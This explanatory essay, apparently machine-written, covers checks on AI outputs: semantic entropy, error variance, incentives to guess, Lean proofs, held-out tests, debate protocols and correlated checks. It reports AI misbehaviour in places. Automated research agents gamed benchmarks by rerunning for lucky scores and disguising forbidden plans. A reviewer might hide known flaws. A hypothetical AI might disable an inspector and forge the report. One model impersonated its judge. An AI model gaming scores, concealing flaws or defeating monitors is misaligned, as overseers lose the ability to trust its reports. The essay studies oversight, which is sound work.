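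H = −Σ p ln p,

where p is the share of answers in each group. (The main version weights answers by the probability the model gave them. The simpler version here only counts them, and works about as well.)

If ten answers fall into groups of 4, 3 and 3, then

H = −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3) ≈ 1.09 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30. Ten identical answers give 0, even if all ten are wrong.

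Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted which answers were wrong with an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy based on exact wording reached 0.691, and having the model judge whether its own answer was true reached 0.698. The models tested, such as Llama 2, are now very old, and self-judgement seemed to improve with model size, so it may compare better in newer models.

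The method is meant to catch arbitrary errors, where the answer depends on something irrelevant, such as the random numbers used to generate it. For example, one model sometimes correctly gave KRAS G12C as the protein variant that the drug sotorasib targets, and sometimes gave G12D. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish these errors from misconceptions learned in training, lies told to earn a reward and systematic failures of reasoning. They acknowledge that their method does not help when a model's outputs are systematically bad.

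Disagreement between answers also doesn't show whether the fact was absent or could be derived. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 each time. The right answer is 1, which a related model that reasons before answering found by spelling out the word.

Suppose the company has its code reviewer assess every change ten times. For a derivable flaw, perhaps two of the ten reviews combine the facts from the two files and report the problem. The entropy is 0.50, which gives an engineer reason to look. If the company followed the majority, it would approve the change and lose the warning. For an absent flaw, all ten reviews are likely to approve the change, giving an entropy of 0, as they would for most sound changes. A known flaw also gives 0 if the reviewer conceals it every time.

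### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

How much repeated sampling can achieve depends on how many of a model's errors vary between attempts. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, divided models' errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same across attempts, and variance is the part that changes. *Error-incoherence* is variance as a share of total error. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way.

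On coding tasks, they recorded which tests each attempt passed. If the model's programs pass a test in a share p of attempts, the error on that test is 1 − p, which is the sum of a bias² of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). If the programs fail the test every time, the error is all bias. If they fail it in a tenth of attempts, the error is 0.10, of which 0.01 is bias² and 0.09 is variance, so the error-incoherence is 90%.

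The study used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, which were current in the summer of 2025. The tasks included coding, science and general-knowledge questions, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. Most experiments used at least 30 samples per question.

The share of the models' error that came from variance grew as they reasoned longer or took more actions. Since harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were less consistent. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the share of error due to variance stayed level or rose as model size increased, though the trend was noisy.

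Hägele and colleagues take this as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the coherent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. The result also seems encouraging for an overseer who wants to catch errors by repeating a task, because overseers most need help with long, hard tasks. Averaging can also reduce errors that vary. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but the bias did not change.

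Critics objected to reading the study as reassurance. RobertM's *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) points out that a high share of variance doesn't imply that a model is safe, since the share depends on how the errors divide between bias and variance, not on how harmful they are. Suppose a model's programs fail each of 90 tests in a tenth of attempts, and one further test every time. An average attempt fails ten tests, and 81% of the error is variance. But the test that always fails might be the one that checks who can read customer records, and repeating the task would never fix that failure.

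RobertM also argues that in most of the experiments larger models' errors were at least as consistent as smaller models', and that the paper largely ignores the possibility of deceptive scheming. The research team replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, because they had studied only whether errors are consistent across samples. They agreed that some of their writing had overstated the implications for alignment.

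*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison between attempts at the same question. A long argument may be able to make more answers look plausible than a short one. If so, longer attempts would vary more because of the questions, regardless of the model. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure groups failures that have different causes and need different remedies.

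The choice of tasks matters most for errors the model doesn't know about. Bias and variance can be measured only on tasks with a definite right answer, and Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objectives matched what people wanted on the tasks they used. They worry that where the objectives are poorly specified, bias would come to dominate as models get more capable. One example is training on the verdicts of an evaluator with fixed blind spots, after which the model could give the same wrong answer in all ten of ten attempts.

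### Why models guess

Even when a model's answers vary, each one may sound certain. Kalai and colleagues give two reasons why models guess instead of admitting that they don't know.

The first comes from learning to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can only learn them by seeing them. Alan Turing estimated the chance that the next item in a sample will be new as the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once. So if 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are about people whose birthdays appear only once, about 20% of further birthday statements would be about people the model has never come across.

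From this, Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate for birthdays, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of facts that appear once, N is the number of training examples, 364 is the number of wrong dates for each person, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. With s = 0.20, a billion examples and δ = 0, the model gets at least 18.9% wrong. With a million examples, the guaranteed minimum drops to 7.7% because the third term is much larger.

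In this proof, the model makes these mistakes even though its training data contain no errors. But the result applies to calibrated models that have only learned to predict text. Kalai and colleagues note that someone could easily build a system that never hallucinates by combining a question-and-answer database with a calculator and having it respond "I don't know" to everything else.

Kalai and colleagues' second reason is that tests reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

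They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with confidence p then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper gives the penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) Answering with 60% confidence has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should say "I don't know". With 90% confidence, the expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6, so it should answer.

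Evaluators can set several confidence thresholds for the same questions and check whether the model abstains more as the threshold rises. Kalai and colleagues call this *behavioural calibration*. The model doesn't have to state a probability, which would often sound unnatural in conversation.

The scheme works only if the grader can recognise wrong answers. Suppose the grader accepts half of them as correct. Answering with 60% confidence then has an expected score of 0.6 + 0.2 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so the scheme again rewards guessing. Graders are most likely to make this mistake on the tasks where people most need a model to admit uncertainty, such as safety research.

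### How often current models admit ignorance

Some benchmarks now penalise wrong answers. One is *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI models. It covers factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer neither raises nor lowers the score. In November 2025, the leading models scored only slightly above 0 on the original version (Artificial Analysis, 2025). A year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the revised version with a score of 67.

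The table shows how three Claude models reached their scores. The figures for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 come from Artificial Analysis (2026), which tested both models on the original questions. Fable 5.2 was tested on a revised version, which is harder because it leaves out questions that had become too easy. The last column applies the 3-point penalty that goes with a threshold of 0.75.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Net score | Score if a wrong answer cost 3 |
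|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 22.0% | 12.6% | 43 | −1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 23.8% | 9.0% | 43 | −4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 43 |

Fable 5.1 answered slightly more questions correctly than Fable 5 but also guessed more, so their net scores were the same. A penalty of one point for a wrong answer corresponds to a threshold of 0.5, so a guess is worthwhile when it is more likely right than wrong. With the higher penalty, Fable 5.1 does worse than Fable 5, although both models might have abstained more often if they had expected that penalty.

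Fable 5.2 gives far fewer wrong answers, mainly because it gets more questions right. Of the questions it doesn't get right, it still answers more than half wrongly instead of declining to answer, a share that Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. The rate is 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, so frontier models can learn to decline. However, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported in 2026 that the rate rose by 14 points to 50% in Opus 5, because it answered more often when uncertain than the previous Opus model.

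A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. The tiny model LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8%, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. The rate is therefore informative only alongside accuracy.

Ignorance is probably also easier to recognise in these benchmarks than in the code reviewer's work. An obscure name is a clue that a model may not know the answer, but a change that fails on only one server can look ordinary.

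### How much checking to buy

The less capable reviewer's estimates are honest, but giving every change the same 4% doesn't direct anyone to the 40 flawed ones.

Penalties for wrong answers don't help either. The reviewer is 96% confident that each change is safe, so no threshold makes it approve the sound changes and abstain on the flawed ones. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong approval loses 3 points and approving a change has an expected score of 0.96 − 0.04 × 3 = 0.84, so the reviewer approves all 1,000. With a threshold of 0.99, a wrong approval loses 99 points and the expected score is −3, so it answers "I don't know" for all 1,000.

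The estimate can still help the company decide how much checking to pay for. Suppose an engineer can inspect a change for $200 and always finds any flaw, while a flaw that reaches customers costs $10,000. A 4% risk has an expected cost of $400 per change, so inspecting all 1,000 changes is worthwhile. If the reviewer were overconfident and put the risk at 1%, the expected cost would appear to be only $100, and the company would skip the inspections. It would save $200,000 on them but lose $400,000 to flaws.

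If the company can inspect only 250 changes and every change has the same estimate, it might as well choose at random, and would find 10 flaws on average. A better reviewer might recognise which changes depend on server settings it hasn't seen, and give 100 of these a 20% chance of a flaw and the other 900 changes a 2.2% chance. This reviewer is also calibrated, and its estimates still add up to about 40 flaws. But by inspecting those 100 changes and 150 of the others, the company would find about 23 flaws, even though the reviewer did not know about any of them.

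## Which checks work whatever the model believes?

An engineer who inspects a change can find a flaw that the code reviewer didn't know about, because the engineer examines the code, not the reviewer. Other checks that compare an output with the world or with the rules of logic also work whether the model was lying, mistaken or guessing. But every check depends to some extent on what a person or another AI model knows. This dependence is smallest for machine-checked proof and largest for asking an AI model for its opinion.

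### Machine-checked proof

A proof assistant is a program that takes a theorem and its proof, both written in a formal language, and checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. An AI system can write both without understanding the proof or believing the theorem.

In October 2026, OpenAI used the proof assistant Lean to check its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Waves can focus intensely, but according to the conjecture they do so only briefly. Yang Liang (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破*, a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, dates the proof to 18 October and the Lean version to the following day. The proof covers every dimension, and two other famous conjectures follow from it.

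A week later, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced the result and described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". Experts still have to turn them into understanding, but people can know the theorem is true before that happens.

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) explains that formal proof is meant to take expertise and persuasion out of checking. Lean accepts only valid steps, so a model that has learned to impress its judges with confident wording can't use that skill to get a proof accepted.

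Formal proof can also reveal errors that nobody was hiding. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to tens of thousands of pages, and no one person had fully understood it. When the startup Axiom Math formalised the proof in November 2026, it found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers. The mathematicians presumably believed what they had written, so questioning them about their honesty would not have revealed the errors.

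### What Lean cannot check

Lee (2026) points out in *(auto)formalization, but why* that a checked proof establishes a formal statement relative to the axioms and assumptions the proof uses. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended.

A formal statement can differ from the intended one in ways that are easy to miss. For Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), subtraction never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. As a result, the equation (n − 1) + 1 = n is false when n is 0. An author who forgets this convention may prove a different theorem from the one intended. A statement can also contain conditions that nothing satisfies. Lean would accept a proof that every number both above 10 and below 10 is prime, because there are no such numbers.

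Someone therefore has to read the formal statement, but this is usually much less work than reading the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that checking the translation in an earlier OpenAI release means reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The release also lists the axioms behind each result. Lean lets an author assume a step without proving it, but the assumption then appears among the axioms.

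*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives a more extreme example. One of OpenAI's October papers, about the Riemann zeta function, is 199 pages long, but its formal statement is nine lines. The statement uses the definition of the function from Lean's standard mathematics library, which leaves little room for a mistranslation.

Someone still has to read the formal statements to check that they match the original problems. OpenAI released that paper on 6 October with results on 371 other problems, and supplied complete Lean proofs for 42% of the total. Four days later, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet done this check.

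AI systems increasingly do the translating themselves, and they have become much better at it. Quanta Magazine reports that Meta's attempt to formalise 26 textbooks, published in May 2026, was full of errors. In September, experts accepted a formalisation of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic had produced in 11 days using many AI agents. By November, Anthropic could do the same work in 30 hours.

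Engineers can prove things about software too. The company in the running example could ask for a proof that no change lets an unauthorised person read customer records. The proof would fail for the change that removes an access check, even if the reviewer had missed the problem or chosen not to mention it.

The 20 absent flaws are harder because they depend on a server's settings. A proof about the code would have to assume something about those settings, such as how long the server waits for a reply. If the assumption is false, the code still fails even though the proof is valid. But the assumption is written down, so an engineer can compare it with the real server.

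The main limitation is that people can't formally state most of what they care about. No one has a formal definition of "safe to release" that covers everything a company would want from a change to its code. Some scientific results can't be stated formally either. OpenAI announced three discoveries on 26 October, and according to Yang, Lean had verified the ones in mathematics and computer science, while physicists were still reviewing the one in physics.

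### Tests and measurements

When there is no formal statement to prove, people can run a test instead. A test can reveal a failure that nobody predicted or can yet explain.

If a program fails on a fraction f of its inputs, the chance that at least one of n random tests exposes the problem is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a program fails on 1% of inputs, 100 random tests have a 63% chance of finding at least one failure. A program that fails on 0.3% of inputs or more has less than a 5% chance of passing 1,000 random tests in a row, so one that passes them all probably fails less often than that.

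This reasoning depends on the tests resembling real use. If engineers run the code on a test machine with ordinary settings, a flaw that appears only on one unusual server has an f of 0, and a million successful tests would provide no evidence about it. Running the code on a copy of that server could expose the flaw on the first day. The engineers would need to know which server to copy, but not what was wrong with the code.

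Overseers of the SmartVault could install more sensors, such as cameras that watch one another. Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to have many independent sensors, but they give two reasons for not relying on them. A capable system may find a way around them, and it seems unnecessarily dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it. Sending someone to look at the diamond doesn't avoid the problem, because an inspector is also a kind of sensor. In the worst case, the AI incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspection report itself.

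Both reasons concern a system that searches for plans that look good on the sensors. Such a search can defeat good sensors without any intention to deceive. Suppose each of three sensors misses 10% of bad plans, and their errors are independent. All three will miss the same bad plan only once in 1,000. A single bad plan will almost certainly be caught, but an AI that searches through 10,000 bad plans will find about ten that all three miss.

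The code reviewer does not choose code for its ability to pass the company's tests, so more testing should help with its honest mistakes. If the company trained the reviewer on the test results, it would need other tests, kept out of training, to find out whether the code had really improved.

### Benchmarks for automated researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner used this precaution in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They had AI agents look for ways to train misbehaviour out of other models. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and concealing uncertainty. In the main experiments, the agents tried to improve small open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

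Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, spend about half an hour training the model with it, and receive scores on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

A model that goes from 0.40 to 0.70 has closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is lower than an ordinary average when results are uneven. If a method closes 0.50, 0.50 and 0.02 of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 0.34 but the geometric mean is 0.17. A method that fails to improve results on even one benchmark scores 0.

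The agents never saw the benchmarks' test questions, and they did not know the researchers had kept back another benchmark for each problem. On all ten problems, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on this extra benchmark. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when agents had only one benchmark to improve, their gains did not carry over.

For seven of the problems, Chen and colleagues also tested ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison was unequal because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the best of many noisy scores exaggerates how good the chosen method is. If random noise moves each score by about 2 points (one standard deviation), the best of 150 equally good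 methods will look about 5 points better than it is.

Some agents exploited this noise deliberately. The researchers judged that 39 of the 1,601 methods involved cheating, and in 26 of these the agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier score. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others copied the format of a benchmark into their training data or tried to disguise a forbidden plan. Only one of the 39 methods, a lucky rerun, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became the method that the researchers reported.

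This is a good example of oversight because nobody had to trust the agents. The held-out benchmark would show whether the model had improved even if an agent misunderstood why its method worked or had no idea whether it would.

However, benchmarks measure only what someone has thought to measure. To check that the new training had not damaged a model's other abilities, the researchers tested its general knowledge, school maths and ability to follow precise instructions. On all ten problems, the winning method made the model worse at following instructions, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points. These methods still passed, because with 200 test prompts a drop of that size could be due to chance. The researchers accept that this check can rule out a collapse but can't show that a model's abilities are unchanged.

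The benchmark for deception has a different weakness. The researchers scored the agents' methods on parts of MASK, whose usual honesty score rates a model with no belief as highly as an honest one. A training method could therefore raise that score by leaving the model confused or evasive. The held-out benchmark and the ability tests make this less likely, but they do not measure whether the model still has the beliefs it had before training.

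Chen and colleagues chose problems that already had public benchmarks. They contrast these with tasks such as eliciting latent knowledge, where success is hard to measure. They note that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to study. Other failures may appear only after days of work, which would make each attempt slow and expensive. They also did not test whether their improvements would survive a long period of further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

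As tasks become more open-ended, AI models do more of the measuring. In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on a safety audit, close to the released model's 72%. The audit tool, Petri, has one AI model talk to the model under test and an AI judge grade the conversation. A misjudgement by the judge would therefore affect the score in a way that an error by the agent would not.

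### Critics and debate

An AI model can also help people check an output themselves. A critic is a model that searches the output for flaws and points them out, which is useful because confirming a flaw is often much easier than finding it. An engineer might need a day to find one of the 10 derivable flaws in the reviewer's approved changes. If a critic points to the line where a function can return an empty result and the line that assumes it never does, the engineer can confirm the flaw in a minute.

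In this case, neither the reviewer nor the engineer knew about the flaw, and perhaps the critic didn't either until someone asked it to look. The critic worked out something new, whereas a lie detector or an ELK method could only have revealed what the reviewer already knew.

A critic may also invent flaws, so the original model needs a chance to reply. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei developed this idea into a training method called debate. Two AI models argue for different answers, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. When a claim is too complicated to judge, the debaters break it into smaller ones and pursue only the one they disagree about, until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to check directly. The method's developers hope that lying will be a losing strategy because the opponent can always point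 to the false part.

Christiano and colleagues considered whether this kind of help could solve ELK. AI assistants could speed up what they call "doing science", meaning all the ordinary ways people improve their understanding of the world. People who understood more would be harder to fool. But ordinary training might give a model some knowledge using far fewer resources than any process people can follow. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does. The second might take far more resources to train. The predictor could then have knowledge that its overseers couldn't gain from any debate they had the resources to run.

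The reviewer's absent flaws pose a different problem, because the debaters don't know the answer either. They could point out that a change depends on server settings they haven't seen, which would show an engineer where to look, but arguing wouldn't reveal the settings. Debate can turn derivable facts into known ones, but absent facts have to come from a test or from somebody who has the information.

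### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debaters who have all the relevant facts may still be unable to use them. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this problem in 2020 in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*. A debater can present a long argument for a false conclusion in which every step looks plausible. The opponent may know that the argument contains a mistake but be unable to find it.

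Factoring large numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a number with hundreds of digits is the product of two different primes and fails Fermat's test. Failing the test proves that the number is not prime but gives no hint of its factors. A debater claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into 100 ranges, and asserts in a separate step for each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one step is false, because the smaller prime lies in one of the ranges, but finding the false step could take longer than the age of the universe.

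Here the opponent can still win by showing the judge the result of Fermat's test. Other debates may have no such shortcut, and the opponent can only protest that something is wrong. The judge can't give this much weight, since a dishonest opponent could make the same protest against a sound argument.

If one of an argument's 100 steps is bad, a judge who checks one step at random will find it 1% of the time, and would have to check 95 steps to have a 95% chance of finding it. If each step rests on 100 smaller claims and one of those 10,000 claims is false, a single check will find it 0.01% of the time. The debater with the flawed argument would almost always win, so training would reward such arguments.

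The debater who made the argument may not know where the flaw is either. It might have assembled plausible steps toward the desired conclusion without checking any of them. A perfect lie detector could reveal that the debater doubts its conclusion, but would find no step the debater believes is false.

### The prover–estimator protocol

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, 2025) proposes a way round this problem. The two debaters have different jobs:

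1. The prover breaks its main claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one of these claims and argues that its probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

The estimator doesn't have to find the flaw. In a simplified version of the factoring example, it could give each of the 100 steps a probability of 0.99. If these probabilities were independent, the chance that the whole argument is sound would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the estimates do not support the prover's conclusion. To win, the prover must find a step whose estimate is wrong in a direction it can predict. But the prover doesn't know which step is false either, and a step it picks at random has a 99% chance of being true, which matches the estimate.

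The same arithmetic is a problem for honest provers. Suppose all 100 steps are true, but the estimator again gives each a probability of 0.99. The conclusion then looks only 37% likely, and the prover has to show that 0.99 should have been 1. A judge could hardly detect such a small error in any one step.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be stable, meaning roughly that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not much change the probability of the main one. A chain of 100 essential steps is not stable, but an argument from ten independent measurements, any six of which would be enough, is much more so. With the measurements, lowering the probability that each is correct from 1 to 0.99 reduces the probability of the conclusion by less than one in a million.

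When a claim has a stable argument, the honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. In earlier versions of debate, the honest debater might have had to solve an impossibly hard problem to win. Nobody knows yet how many of the claims that matter in practice have stable arguments. Long mathematical proofs generally don't, though a proof assistant can check every step of them.

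Later experiments have given some support to debate in general. Kenton and colleagues, whose model had learned to impersonate its judge, reported in 2026 that training with debate reduced such behaviour. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also reports positive results. Both studies used questions with known answers so the researchers could tell whether the judge was right.

The prospects are worse for questions that require weighing a large body of evidence. Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, warn that existing protocols such as debate may not work for overall safety assessments, because they lack a good way to combine evidence with correlated errors. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance of all ten being wrong would be one in ten billion. If all ten depend on the same assumption, and it has a 5%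 chance of being false, that chance is at least 5%. AI agents that share weights and training data are likely to share assumptions too, and two of them may never question those assumptions in a debate.

### How well do models judge research?

An overseer could skip the debate and ask an AI model to judge which piece of research is better. The judgment depends entirely on the model's knowledge, and the models researchers have tested do not seem good at judging research.

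*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers chose which proposal they preferred in each pair, discussed their disagreements, and could then change their scores. To make the labels reliable, the benchmark uses only strong preferences. An experienced researcher would agree with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of them.

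That is barely better than guessing. With 92 pairs, a model choosing at random would, 95% of the time, score between roughly 40% and 60%.

One reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the model had a fair chance. By the reader's estimate, the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and the model wrote very little before answering and could not search the web. More time might improve both scores and change the gap between them.

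Baig and colleagues' benchmark also measures agreement with experienced researchers, who may not prefer the proposal that would have produced the more useful result. A future model that scored 100% might have excellent judgement, or it might have learned to predict the researchers' opinions, including their shared mistakes.

*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) points to another way a model's judgements can look better than they are. In that study, AI judges matched a human panel's ranking of research proposals less closely than individual human reviewers did. Some AI judges gave scores close to the panel's but put the proposals in a different order. For instance, if a panel scores three proposals 6.0, 6.2 and 6.4, and a model scores them 6.4, 6.2 and 6.0, the scores differ by less than 0.3 on average, but the order is reversed. The models came closest to human reviewers when judging how clear and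 detailed a proposal was. They did worse on novelty and feasibility, which require more knowledge of the subject.

The automated researchers, by contrast, outperformed experienced people when their ideas could be scored on a benchmark. A model may be able to produce a good idea without being able to recognise it, and the overseer then needs another way to find out which ideas are good.

### The cost of shared blind spots

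An overseer who can't find one reliable check might combine several imperfect ones. How well this works depends on whether the checks miss the same things.

Suppose the company has used a perfect ELK method and rejected the 10 changes whose flaws the code reviewer knew about, which leaves 30 flaws in 990 changes. It then buys an automated test that catches 60% of flaws and never rejects a sound change. The test should find 18 of the 30, leaving 12 flaws in 972 changes (1.2%).

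But the supplier probably measured the 60% figure on flaws that people already knew how to find, which are more like the derivable flaws than the absent ones. Suppose the test catches 6 of the 10 derivable flaws but, because it runs on a machine with ordinary settings, only 4 of the 20 absent ones. That leaves 20 flaws in 980 changes (2.0%). If each flaw that reaches customers still costs $10,000, the company will lose $80,000 more than it expected.

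Adding a second test may not help much. If two tests each miss a share m of the flaws, and r is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

m² + r × m(1 − m).

The table shows what happens if each test really does catch 60% of the 30 flaws, so that m = 0.4.

| Correlation between the tests' misses | Share of flaws that both miss | Flaws left, on average | Flaws left per 1,000 remaining changes |
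|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 16% | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 28% | 8.4 | 8.7 |
| 1 (the same flaws) | 40% | 12 | 12.3 |

If the two tests miss exactly the same flaws, the second adds nothing to the first. Using AI models from different companies does not guarantee independence, as Zhou found with a panel of three.

The company can do better by adding a check that fails for different reasons than the first. After the first test, 4 derivable and 16 absent flaws remain. A second AI model that reads the same files might find some of the 4, but it has no more information about the server than the first reviewer had. A trial on a copy of the real server might catch 12 of the 16 absent flaws and none of the derivable ones. That would leave 8 flaws in 968 changes (0.8%), even though no person or AI involved knew about the 12 flaws before the trial.
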